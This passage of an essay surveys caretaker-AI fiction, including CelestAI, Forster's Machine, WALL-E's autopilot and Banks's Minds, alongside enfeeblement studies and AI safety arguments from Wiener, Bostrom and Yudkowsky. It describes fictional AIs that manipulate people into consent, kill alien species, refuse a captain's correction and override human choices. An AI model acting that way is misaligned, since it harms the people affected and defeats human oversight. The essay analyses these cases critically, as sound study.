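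They also compare CelestAI with the alternatives. A 2016 blog post, also titled *Friendship is Optimal*, treats the story as a perfect example of getting a godlike AI wrong by the tiniest amount. It considers humanity absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who might try to build such an AI, because most people survive and have their values satisfied. Readers who expect the next AI to be the one with the smile plague may decide that Hanna did well.

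The same post still finds the story horrifying and asks for "rather tighter consent rules". It also objects that CelestAI makes new minds to satisfy the old ones without first checking whether the old ones' values are sane or ethical. A man who wants a hundred adoring companions gets them, and they are people too, happy because CelestAI designed them to be happy with him. *varieties of doom* makes the related point that the friends CelestAI creates for each person are worth as much as that person, yet exist only to be that person's perfect companions.

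That essay also suggests why CelestAI bothers with them. It could keep everyone company by itself, but people would resent spending all day with something so much better than they are. Friends of about their own ability help them forget that CelestAI is behind everything they see. The essay also predicts that people will invent more and more elaborate games with its help, largely to distract themselves from no longer having a future outside its care.

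Some of the disagreement is about whether people survive uploading. Uploading destroys the body, so if the pony is only a copy, CelestAI has killed nearly everyone on Earth and replaced them with contented lookalikes. People who think a person is a pattern of memory and character that can continue in a computer don't see any deaths. The 2016 post takes this view and is impatient with the other. But somebody who is unsure has a strong reason to refuse, and CelestAI's assurances shouldn't count for much, since it would want them to agree whichever view is right.

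CelestAI's treatment of aliens is a problem even for readers who are confident that they would survive. It kills whole intelligent species because Hanna's definition leaves them out, and no amount of happiness in Equestria makes that acceptable. The typical reaction in *MLP* may still be right about human lives, many of which are so bad that Equestria would be an improvement, but it is much harder to defend as a view of the whole universe. Iceman has since retracted the story as a forecast, though not because he changed his mind about the ending.

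### Pluribus

The American television series *Pluribus* (2025) tells a similar story without a machine. Scientists pick up a radio signal from space that contains the recipe for a virus, which spreads and joins nearly everybody on Earth into a single, contented mind. Thirteen people are immune, including Carol Sturka, a bad-tempered novelist in New Mexico whose partner dies on the night the virus spreads.

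The joined people, known as the Others, are desperate to please her. When she complains that her supermarket is empty, they restock it. When she sarcastically asks for a hand grenade, they bring her a real one. They won't deliberately kill anything and won't even pick an apple. They tell her frankly that they mean to make her one of them as soon as they work out how, because they are sure she will be happier.

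Many critics took the Others for a satire on chatbots. The Others know everything humanity knows, agree with whoever is talking to them, and flatter people. When Carol asks about her romance novels, they say they love them as much as they love Shakespeare. The show's creator, Vince Gilligan, has said in interviews that he wasn't thinking of AI, since he had the idea years before ChatGPT came out, but that viewers are welcome to see it there. He detests AI, and the closing credits say that humans made the show.

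The critics' comparison to chatbots fits how the Others behave better than what they plan to do. A chatbot may flatter its users to keep them coming back, but it doesn't need to absorb them. CelestAI does need to absorb people, and like the Others it looks after those who refuse while it tries to get them to join. The biggest difference is that the Others were ordinary people until recently, and they all recommend the change they went through. Their recommendation is about as reliable as Sledge's praise for the humanoids after his operation. Some of the immune don't need persuading, though. A few enjoy being waited on by the whole world, and a girl in Peru asks to join and does.

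The Others also have a consent rule. They need Carol's stem cells to convert her, but they won't take them from her body unless she agrees, and she refuses. She still grows fond of one of them, and for a while she seems almost happy. In the last episode of the first season, she learns that they are making the stem cells from eggs she froze years earlier, which they can use without touching her. She goes home and asks for an atom bomb, and they deliver it.

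## Comfort that leaves people unable to act

CelestAI needs people's agreement and goes to great lengths to get it. In other stories, people need no persuading. They hand one task after another to machines that do the job better, and each decision is sensible. Their unused skills fade until they can neither run the system that looks after them nor live without it. The humanoids made Underhill and his neighbours idle by forbidding them to do things, but the people in these stories are free to do the work themselves and see no reason to.

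Each decision to use a machine also makes the next one easier. Suppose a man takes an hour to cook dinner and a machine takes a minute. After five years without practice, he would need two hours and might burn the food, so on an ordinary evening he has even more reason to use the machine. He is in trouble only if the machine breaks, and by then his neighbours can't help him because they have stopped being able to cook too.

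### Vashti's room

Forster, an English novelist better known for *Howards End*, showed the end of this process in "The Machine Stops" (1909). Vashti lives in a small six-sided room underground. She is about five feet tall and has no teeth or hair, and her armchair carries her across the floor. She knows several thousand people but talks to them through a glowing blue plate and hardly ever meets one. The plate loses the finer shades of expression, but she thinks the image is good enough for practical purposes. She gives ten-minute lectures on the history of music to people listening from their own armchairs.

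Her son Kuno, who lives on the other side of the world, asks her to visit him in person. She is free to go, and the journey takes two days by air-ship. She presses a button, the wall opens on a tunnel, and she is so frightened that she goes back to her chair. When she does travel, she is furious with an attendant for putting out a hand to stop her falling. She asks the attendant to cover the window as they cross the Himalayas, because the mountains give her no ideas.

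In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops," a passenger boarding an airship drops his copy of the Book of the Machine, the manual that tells people which button to press for every need. At home the floor would have lifted it back to him. Here he leaves the book where it fell and feels the muscles of his arm to find out how they failed him.

This world's Central Committee does use some force. Its officials examine babies at birth and kill those who look likely to be strong. It punishes offenders by putting them out on the surface, where the air is supposed to kill them. Kuno trains his muscles in secret and climbs out through an old ventilation shaft without a permit. The Mending Apparatus, which looks like a mass of long white worms, drags him back, and the Committee threatens him with exile. But Vashti never comes up against any of this because she wants nothing the Committee forbids, and most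 people seem to be like her.

### The last people who understood it

Some years later the Committee abolishes the respirators that people need on the surface, and hardly anyone objects. People begin to worship the Machine openly, though in theory they still know that men built it. Forster writes that they serve it with "increased efficiency and decreased intelligence". The engineers who understood the whole Machine died long ago. They left full directions, but each of their successors has learned only a portion, and the better a man knows his own duties, the less he understands his neighbour's.

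In "The Machine Stops", the first sign of trouble is a gasping noise in Vashti's music. She complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward her complaint to the Central Committee. Nothing happens, and after a while she hears the noise as part of the tune. People also get used to mouldy artificial fruit and stinking bathwater, and they stop treating the faults as warnings. One night, all over the world, beds fail to appear, and the Committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending.

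When communications fail, the hum that everyone has heard since birth stops too, and the silence kills thousands. Vashti finds Kuno among the dying in the tunnel outside her room. He tells her he has met people living on the surface, so exile was not always fatal. A falling air-ship then destroys the city and kills them both.

### Two failures aboard the *Axiom*

In the Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008), people have left an Earth buried in rubbish on a space cruise that the company promised would last five years. Almost 700 years later, their descendants are still aboard the ship, the *Axiom*. They ride in floating chairs, drink their meals from cups and talk to each other through screens, even when they are side by side. Their bones have shrunk, and a passenger who falls out of his chair can't get up. When a small robot called WALL-E accidentally switches off one woman's screen, she looks around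 and discovers that the ship has a swimming pool.

A probe brings back a living plant, which under the ship's procedures means it is time to go home. The autopilot tries to get rid of the plant because it is following a secret order from 2110, when the head of the company decided that the clean-up of Earth had failed and told the autopilots never to return. When the captain points out that the plant proves the order is out of date, the autopilot replies that this is irrelevant.

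*The Rise and Fall of Robotic World (A case study of WALL-E)* (2022) interprets the autopilot's conduct as a sign that humans take better precautions for each other than robots do. But the autopilot was following an order from a human executive, and the order may well have been right when he gave it in 2110. His mistake was to set no end date or condition for lifting it, so after he died nobody had the authority to withdraw it.

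The outdated order is a separate failure from the passengers' dependence. If the autopilot had accepted the plant as evidence, it would have taken home people who couldn't stand. Fit and curious passengers would still have faced an autopilot that refused to turn round, although they might have dealt with it quickly. A review every ten years would have fixed the order, but the passengers would still have needed years of exercise and schooling.

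The two failures make each other worse. The order stretches a five-year cruise to 700 years, which gives people time to weaken. Their weakness then helps keep the order in force, because the captain has to stand up and walk before he can switch off the autopilot by hand.

*WALL-E* is much more hopeful than "The Machine Stops". The ship's computer can still answer questions about Earth, and the captain stays up late asking it about farming and dancing. After the landing, people start planting with robots' help. They have forgotten nearly everything, but the computer that stores this knowledge still works. Forster's characters need to know how the Machine works just when it has stopped and they can no longer consult it.

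### Russell's trillion years

AI researchers call this kind of decline *enfeeblement*. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) defines it as people becoming physically or mentally weaker because AI systems help them or interfere with them. It warns that weakened people might mismanage dangerous technologies they had inherited, and recommends tracking abilities such as attention span, numeracy and working memory so that somebody would notice a decline. Without such a record, people may get used to the decline, as Vashti's neighbours did when they stopped noticing the smell of their bathwater.

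*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book about keeping control of AI, uses both stories to explain the danger. Russell writes that the more than a hundred billion people who have ever lived have spent about a trillion years in total learning and teaching, or roughly ten years each. They had to, because knowledge on paper does nothing until someone learns it. Machines that could run civilisation by themselves would remove this practical reason to learn. People would become passengers on an endless cruise, as in *WALL-E*, and would find it very hard to reverse the change.

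Well-designed machines might understand that people want to stay competent, and refuse to do everything for them. Russell accepts this but expects "myopic, lazy humans" to disagree with the machines. He calls the problem a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that suit each person add up to a bad result for everyone.

In a hypothetical town of a million people that depends on a machine, each extra resident who can repair it saves every resident $1 in expected losses. Training costs a resident $10,000 and saves the town $1 million, but that resident gains only $1, so nobody trains.

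The town could solve this by paying a few hundred people to learn, as it already pays firefighters. That would keep the machine running, but the other residents would be as dependent as before. Russell cares about them too, so he asks for a change of culture towards autonomy and ability, which he compares to Sparta's military ethos. He calls this human preference engineering on a global scale and thinks people might need superintelligent machines to help with it. This remedy is awkward because machines that reshape what people want are one of the dangers in these stories.

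Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, also uses *WALL-E* in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI systems with incentives to be very helpful could produce the same helplessness while doing only what people told them to do. His early signs are people who can't find their way around their own neighbourhood without Google Maps or call their families without a list of contacts. These examples are fairly weak, because forgetting a phone number matters little while the phone works. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a more serious loss, in which people who let AI handle their money, careers and relationships may lose the ability to recognise bad advice, and so not know when to stop relying on it.

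In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) thinks that Russell's emphasis on knowledge and autonomy misses the most important risk, that people could lose the capacity to care. By this he means the capacity to find that something matters and commit to it without guarantees. This describes Vashti at the window rather well, since she could have learned the names of the mountains from the attendant but didn't want to. But she still cares about music and her lectures, so her interests have shrunk rather than disappeared.

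### What happens when researchers take the AI away

Several recent studies have let people work with AI and then measured how well they do without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised experiments. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

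Part of that gap may be an artefact, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and the chatbot could help weak students solve three. In the second experiment, they first tested everyone without help. The gap narrowed to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% against 89%, and the chatbot group skipped more often.

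How people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use it, so those who asked for hints may have been keener to learn, although the groups had done about equally well on the first test.

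These sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, too short for people to forget fractions, and pay didn't depend on correct answers. The experiments probably measured missed practice and a reluctance to go back to working alone. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the effects of either last until the next day. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked an AI for help more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. People who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more.

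*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a longer, randomised experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school students. An ordinary chatbot raised students' scores in maths practice by 48%, but in a later exam without it, those students scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI. A second version, which guided students through a problem without simply giving the solution, raised practice scores by 127% and did not lower exam scores.

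All these people were practising or learning, whereas doctors who perform colonoscopies already have a skill to lose. Some now use AI that points out possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2025 study of 19 doctors in Poland and 1,443 procedures done without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so something else may have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

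Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of procedures before the AI and 27.2% after it (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73, so a loss that large is unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible.

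The seven inexperienced doctors found more growths while they had the AI and showed no clear change once it was gone. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, which makes their results less certain. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, describes a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the AI.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) cites a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Their worry is reasonable, but the studies so far give more reason to worry about students who skip the practice than about experts who have already had it.

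### What would have to be true

Both stories assume that people don't replace the skills they lose with others that are just as useful. In the past, people often did replace them. Few people can weave cloth now, but most have used the time to learn something else. They could do this because a loom only weaves, which left the weavers' grandchildren other work that no machine did. A machine that can do everything leaves no such work. Vashti has new skills, such as lecturing for exactly ten minutes, but they are useless without the Machine. Some skills are also needed to learn others. As Liu and colleagues point out, a child who never masters fractions can't go on to algebra, even if a calculator can do the fractions.

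Many people make an effort even when they don't need to. They run marathons although cars are faster, and play chess although computers play better. The stories also seem to be written as if people wouldn't do this, although Forster apparently knew they would. His Committee kills strong babies because they would have grown up longing for trees to climb, and it refuses to let Kuno become a father. In *WALL-E*, one evening of asking questions makes the captain want to go home. But people usually choose efforts they enjoy. Far more would keep up the violin than would study sewage pumps for fun, although a city needs people who understand its pumps more than it needs violinists.

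That leaves institutions, which can pay people to learn about pumps. Forster's world has committees, manuals and many lectures, but none of them gives anyone practice in running the whole Machine. A real institution could require it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026), a mathematical model of people's dependence on AI, suggests that people who do 20% of tasks without AI would keep most of their ability. It also finds that occasional AI failures make people more capable, presumably because they have to take over. The Machine's early faults didn't help Vashti's neighbours in this way, because they could only complain and wait.

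The 20% figure comes from a model. An institution that adopted it would pay for the practice every year but need it only when something broke. Even industries that take safety seriously can neglect practice. According to *The enrichment paradox*, airline pilots may fly by hand for only 5 to 15 minutes per flight, and 38–44% of such pilots failed basic simulator tests of situational awareness.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the right to take a task back is not enough if people couldn't do so in practice. It recommends keeping independent backup systems and human experts, and testing the switch to them in advance. The authorities in "The Machine Stops" eventually try something similar. When the air is already foul and the lights are dim, they ask the people of Sumatra to learn the workings of the central power station, which is in France.

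## Stories in which powerful machines care well

Unlike the authorities in Forster's story, the machine in John W. Campbell's "The Machine" (*Astounding*, February 1935, as Don A. Stuart) notices people's decline while everything still works. It decides to leave so that they will have to look after themselves. *A Requiem For Astounding* (Rogers, 1964), a history of the magazine, describes this as abandoning humanity "for its own good".

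### The machine that left

By the early twenty-second century, the Machine has fed people, kept them warm and governed them for about 150 years. Most of them lounge about or play games, but a few are bored and take up old skills as hobbies. One hobbyist, Tal Mason, has built a propeller plane to a 1940s design and refined the fuel for it. The Machine forbids him to fly it because it is dangerous and he can have a safe automatic air car, the same reasons the humanoids in "With Folded Hands" would have given him.

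Then the air cars, food dispensers and screens stop all over the world, and the Machine explains why. A people much like humans built it thousands of years ago on Dwranl, a planet of Sirius, and told it to improve their lives. It took over their work and their government. After many generations they no longer understood anything and worshipped it as a god. The Machine concluded that it wasn't improving life for the race as a whole, and it left. It came to Earth in the 1950s, and it is now leaving again because it has seen the same thing begin to happen.

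Artificial brains in the magazines of the time tended to go mad and attack their creators, but SF Encyclopedia counts this one among Campbell's more sympathetic machines. When people do badly in its care, it concludes that the care is wrong, whereas the humanoids decide that the person needs surgery.

But the Machine handles its departure very badly. The nights turn cold, the food runs out, and most people become savages and eat each other. The Machine has told them not to worry, because the race will survive even if many individuals die, and the hobbyists know how to grow food. It could have announced that it would supply 5% less food each year. People would have had twenty years to learn farming, with the Machine still there to make up for a bad harvest. It also leaves without letting people vote on it, which is as paternalistic as grounding Tal Mason's plane.

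The cure doesn't last. Tal Mason and some other capable people settle in an abandoned northern city, repair its machinery and farm. A few generations later, their descendants drift south, where they can pick food off the trees. They stop working and begin to worship the memory of the Machine, which they call "Gaht". In the two sequels, aliens called the Tharoo enslave humanity and breed people for particular jobs. After three thousand years, a secretly bred line of very intelligent humans drives the Tharoo off Earth.

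*The computer in science fiction* reads "The Machine" as a warning that a giant computer could be very destructive even if it meant only good. The fruit trees suggest that Campbell had a broader worry. His people decline a second time with no computer near them, so he seems to blame an easy life. If he was right, a machine would have to keep people's lives hard to care for them well.

### A society run by Minds

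The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined the Culture, a society that lives in great comfort for thousands of years without declining. He told Strange Horizons in 2010 that he had been thinking about it since at least the 1970s. The Culture first appeared in his novel *Consider Phlebas* (1987), and he explained how it works in an essay, *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994).

Thirty trillion people live in the Culture, most of them on enormous ring-shaped habitats in space. They have no use for money and usually live for 350 to 400 years. Machines do all the necessary work. The most powerful are the Minds, AIs far beyond human ability that run the starships and many of the habitats. The essay also defends planned economies against markets, but some very rich people still admire Banks. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) lists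 Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman among his declared admirers.

According to Banks, "nothing in the Culture is compulsory". People can produce drugs in their own glands, change sex over a year, or have themselves stored and woken in a later century. They can live forever, though most choose to die. The Culture has no laws, and people who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties. A murderer is offered treatment and gets a *slap-drone*, a machine that follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. Wikipedia's article *The Culture* describes a society that uses force only where necessary to protect others. People may risk their own lives but not anyone else's, which is roughly the limit that Sledge left out of his humanoids' instructions.

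Anyone who dislikes the Culture can move to another civilisation. They lose access to its technology, and Contact, the section that deals with outsiders, makes sure they don't arrive with too much of an advantage over the locals. Large groups can leave as well. Before a war with a people called the Idirans, ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority who voted against it declared themselves neutral, and many never fully rejoined.

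These freedoms also help the Culture find its own faults. If it treats one sex worse, people will change to the other, and the imbalance will create pressure to treat both equally. If most people spend most of their time drugged, Banks expects the Culture to conclude that something is wrong with ordinary life and to improve it. The evidence may not be that clear in practice, because some people will take drugs just for pleasure. But nobody in the Culture has a reason to fake contentment the way Underhill did.

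Banks knew that comfortable people might feel useless. Part of his solution is to let them work as much as they like, since a factory that could run itself can always take on a few human supervisors. Contact also helps poorer civilisations, which Banks says lets everyone else feel "vicariously useful". But Contact is a small part of the Culture, and most citizens rarely come across one of its ships.

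### Aslan and the Minds

Yudkowsky, who wrote "Failed Utopia #4-2", thinks life in Banks's Culture is too easy. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he calls Banks the writer to beat on utopias, but he objects that the Culture's games are complicated without having lasting consequences. He also objects that people ask a Mind when they want something, and that after four hundred years they are no cleverer than when they started.

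His main objection is to the Minds themselves, and he explains it with C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children help a godlike lion, Aslan, to defeat a witch. But Aslan was already gathering an army before they arrived, and he defeats her himself, so the children are only along for the ride. Yudkowsky thinks the Minds have reduced humans to the same position. His argument goes roughly like this:

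1. Imagine two futures with the same health, wealth, freedom and length of life. One has Minds far above everybody else, and the other doesn't.
2. People would prefer the future without Minds, because they would still be the main characters in it.
3. So the Minds are a cost, even if they never harm or manipulate anyone.
4. If people can have the benefits without this cost, they should. They might grow more intelligent themselves, at a pace that suits them, with help from a powerful AI that isn't conscious.

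One objection is that nobody could remove the Minds and keep everything they provide. Yudkowsky answers that this admits the Minds are a drawback people accept in exchange for the benefits. It does, but the benefits may justify the drawback, just as most people would rather own a house without a mortgage but still borrow to buy one.

The second step is also less certain than he expected. One reader commented on the essay that he would definitely want the Minds around, for the sake of diversity, and that he didn't see why he should care, since he wouldn't be the main character anyway. Most people in history could have said the same. A medieval farmer, for example, had no say in the great events of his time. He would have no less say in the Culture, and he would live several centuries longer.

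This works better for the farmer than for humanity. People collectively steered history, even though no single farmer did, and someone may want that to continue. A woman can value living in a democracy even though her vote has never decided an election. But she might give it up to save her child from an illness that only a Mind could cure.

Other readers replied that people don't have to be the best at something for it to be worth doing, and gave human chess players as one example. One reader recalled a scene in Banks's *Look to Windward* in which Ziller, a famous composer, asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. The Mind says it could, but that this takes nothing away from what he has done, just as people still climb mountains when they could take a helicopter.

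Ziller has the same reason to give up composing as Gay Underhill had to give up the violin, but he has a career and an audience that wants his music in particular. She was a child who still hoped to become great, living among adults who had lost their occupations. A better machine seems to do the most harm to people who do something in order to be the best at it or to be needed.

Relationships are safer, because people can need each other without being especially good at anything. A girl who plays in a school concert wants her own father there, even if a Mind has a better ear for music. Banks's people mostly live in shared houses with relatives of several generations, so they have plenty of these relationships. But relationships won't satisfy someone who wants to cure a disease or discover a law of physics, since a Mind could do either first.

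Yudkowsky argues that preventing suffering, as Contact does, can't give life a lasting purpose, because one day there may be no more victims, and until then the Minds could do the job faster. *the culture novels as a dystopia* goes further and calls the work of the Culture's human agents a sham, since the Minds could make artificial agents that would do it better. This might not matter to the people being rescued, but it is a serious problem for a society that uses rescue to make its own members feel needed.

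His alternative also has a problem. If people can grow into Minds, at least one of them will want to do it immediately, as another commenter pointed out, and everybody else will then be a minor character in that person's story. Yudkowsky suggested slowing down time for people who grow too fast, or separating them from the rest. Something would need the power to enforce this on everyone, and people would depend on it much as the Culture's citizens depend on the Minds.

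### Five things people can or can't do

The Minds are at least as powerful as most of the machines in the earlier stories, so power alone doesn't make care stifling. The table compares what four kinds of machine allow.

| Can people... | The humanoids | CelestAI | Asimov's Machines | The Minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| leave? | No, the humanoids follow them to other planets | Not once they upload, except by dying with its agreement | No, the Machines run the whole world's economy | Yes, but without the Culture's technology |
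| refuse help? | No | They can refuse to upload, under growing pressure | Yes, but the Machines allow for it in their plans | Yes, unless they have been violent |
| take risks? | Hardly any | Yes, but accidents in Equestria aren't permanent | Yes | Yes, with their own lives |
| learn the truth? | In part; the humanoids explain their bans but lie to Sledge | Only as much as it chooses to tell them | No, Calvin has to guess | Mostly, though a Mind could hide things |
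| change the machine's goal? | No | No | No | Not directly; they can vote on what it does |

The freedom to take risks matters less than Sledge thought. Caroline is miserable under Prime Intellect, though she has more of that freedom than anyone on Earth ever had. Byerley is horrified by Asimov's Machines even though people living under them can still take risks.

The writers put more weight on refusing help. Once the humanoid would no longer leave at Aurora's request, Underhill lost everything else on the list. CelestAI's success at getting people to agree suggests that a right to refuse is worth little to people who can't find out the truth. Being able to leave makes refusal safer, because people who refuse and stay may find that life has become unbearable without the machine's help, as it did for those left on CelestAI's Earth.

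Permission to leave is little use to someone as weak and frightened as Forster's Vashti. Campbell's hobbyists have no say in whether the Machine leaves, but some of them survive because they can grow food. People who leave the Culture would need such skills too. Banks hopes that lifelong education will keep people there from decadence, but he says little about whether they could manage without their machines.

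Sledge most wanted the power to change the machine's goal, and the Culture's citizens don't really have it. They live well anyway, so people don't seem to need this power for a good life while the machine's goals are good. It becomes essential if the goals are bad, because the machine can then take away all their other freedoms.

### Kind masters

The Minds that run the Culture could take away human freedom at any time. Any citizen can call a vote, in which every affected human and conscious machine has one vote. But a machine usually carries out the result, while humans take turns as liaison officers. If the machine refused, the humans could not force it. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* calls the Culture a liberal utopia with "dark places", and this powerlessness is surely one of them. Some political philosophers hold that a slave with a kind master is still unfree,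 because the master could change his mind.

A commentator quoted in Wikipedia's article thinks Banks deliberately put so much power "out of human control" because humans would abuse it and the machines wouldn't. Banks expected the machines to behave because the Culture designs its AIs to enjoy experience and understanding, and he thought such a machine would find it boring to fill the galaxy with copies of itself. CelestAI fills galaxies with computers without getting bored, because Hanna gave it a different goal. The Minds' good behaviour therefore depends on their design, and other AIs have done virtually all of that design work.

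Having many Minds helps most if their failures are independent. If each of five Minds had an independent 1% chance of turning against people, the chance that all five would turn is one in ten billion, and any that stayed good could presumably restrain the others. But if all five inherited the same design, and that design had a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw, the chance would be one in a hundred.

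Banks openly acknowledges how unequal the arrangement is. Starships don't need the people on board, whose status he describes as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The passengers may ask for a bigger park or a detour to watch a supernova, and he says that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen".

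## How the stories entered arguments about AI safety

Several technology leaders admire Banks's novels, but that doesn't show that the novels changed how anyone builds AI. The influence of these stories is easy to overstate because they so closely resemble the arguments about AI. A researcher who warns about overprotective machines may have read Williamson, learned the same lesson from a fairy tale about wishes, or worked it out from how computers behave. A citation can settle the question, but most of the famous warnings about badly specified goals resemble Williamson's story without citing it.

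People who worked with computers took fiction seriously early on. Asimov said the atom bomb had made science fiction "respectable", according to Deseret News' *Isaac Asimov on AI and robots* (2026). In December 1962 the magazine *Computers and Automation* printed *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey by Ascher (1962), a mathematician at Ithaca College. Ascher argued that the stories were valuable less for their predictions than for their concern with the social and moral side of new inventions.

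### Wiener and the monkey's paw

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His best-known warning about automation, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, appeared in the journal *Science*. Wiener (1960) began by rejecting the common belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, programs that learned to play draughts could already beat the people who wrote them.

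Wiener worried mainly about speed. A machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, which makes criticism too late to help. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he should have stopped production. If the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and customers buy only 60,000, about 7 million unsold bottles pile up in that time. An off switch would have saved the owner only if he had known when to use it. Wiener compared him to a patient whose muscles work perfectly but who falls over because they send back no signals about where his legs are.

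Wiener then turned to stories about magic. In Goethe's tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and can't remember how to stop it. In "The Monkey's Paw" by W. W. Jacobs, a father wishes on a dried paw for £200. A man from the factory where his son works comes to say that the machinery has killed the son and the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener advised checking beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" was what people truly wanted, and not just something that looked like it. He also mentioned the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind, but not Williamson, whose story was then thirteen years old.

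In his book *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener retold the story of the paw at greater length and added Čapek's *R.U.R.* as an example of the servant who never talks back. He warned readers not to expect "a comfortable hammock" in which robot slaves would wait on them. The hammock closely resembles Underhill's folded hands, but the image is common and Wiener gives no source for it in the passage. Unlike Williamson, he expected automation to demand more thought from people, because a designer must foresee everything, while someone doing the job by hand can correct mistakes along the way.

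Wiener explained that people usually get what they want by checking each step against what they hoped for and turning back when it looks wrong. They can't do this with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. He would have hated to ride in the first car with automatic steering unless it had a handle he could grab if it headed for a tree. He also had doubts about failsafe devices, since engineers can build one only against a danger they have already recognised. He thought a society should reconsider its goals every generation or so, and he called rigidity of any kind deadly. Sledge, by contrast, made the Prime Directive permanent.

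"The Monkey's Paw" fits some caretaker stories better than others. The paw delivers £200 without regard for the son, who is killed at the factory where he works, much as Lem's machine delivers order without regard for the Phools. Williamson's humanoids, by contrast, would never have let the son into the factory. They also don't follow orders literally, and one refuses to leave when Underhill orders it out of his house.

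Wiener's influence on later researchers is easier to document than Williamson's. In *Human Compatible*, Russell quotes Wiener's sentence about the purpose put into the machine and pairs it with the legend of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, remarks on the strong overlap between the 1960 article and the forum's own discussions of AI risk. The post's surprised tone suggests that at least some people there had reached the same ideas on their own before they read Wiener.

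### False utopia

Bostrom described something closer to a caretaker machine in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He considered how a well-meaning team might give a superintelligence the wrong goal, and included an early version of his paperclip example. He also described a subtler danger, a *false utopia*, which people might at first judge desirable but in which "things essential to human flourishing have been irreversibly lost". He told readers to be careful what they wished for, because they might get it.

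Both parts of his definition matter, because people would resist a new world that everyone could see was bad, and they would lose only some time if they could go back. Two Rivers meets both conditions for most of its people, who welcome the free trial and then find that the humanoids won't leave. The world of Mrs. Davis meets only the first, since Simone can still have the algorithm shut down. But Bostrom's passage doesn't name any story. His advice about wishes is an old proverb, and he could have got the rest by asking what something very powerful would do with a slightly wrong goal.

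### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky developed the wish into a detailed argument in his November 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". He imagined the Outcome Pump, a small time machine that keeps resetting the world until a chosen outcome happens. It has no mind or wishes of its own. A man's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He has no time to explain, so he tells the pump to get her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

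Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a firefighter carries the mother out alive and a 1 in 100 chance that an explosion throws her out. If she can't leave the building any other way, and the pump resets the world until she has left it, the son gets the explosion about 91% of the time, because it is ten times as likely as a rescue. The pump does this without malice, because the explosion is the most likely way to satisfy the request and the son didn't specify that she should be alive.

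The son could add that she must be alive, but then she might survive with terrible injuries or brain damage. Yudkowsky argued that no short list of conditions would be enough, because a safe request would have to include everything the son cares about when he judges one outcome better than another. The inventor in "Failed Utopia #4-2" fails for the same reason, despite his 107 precautions.

The pump has a regret button and is designed to avoid outcomes that lead the user to press it. As the son reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. By the pump's standard this is a success, because he never pressed the button. Similarly, when the humanoids operate on an unhappy man, they eliminate his complaint.

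Yudkowsky took his example from stories about genies, and he also mentioned an internet project whose members tried to write a wish that no genie could twist. Like Wiener, he used familiar folklore to explain an engineering problem. He then turned his argument into fiction with "Failed Utopia #4-2", which appeared a little over a year after the essay. Iceman's story about CelestAI followed in 2012, written partly to interest readers in the same research. By then, writers of caretaker stories were borrowing from AI safety at least as much as researchers were from them.

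### Make us smile

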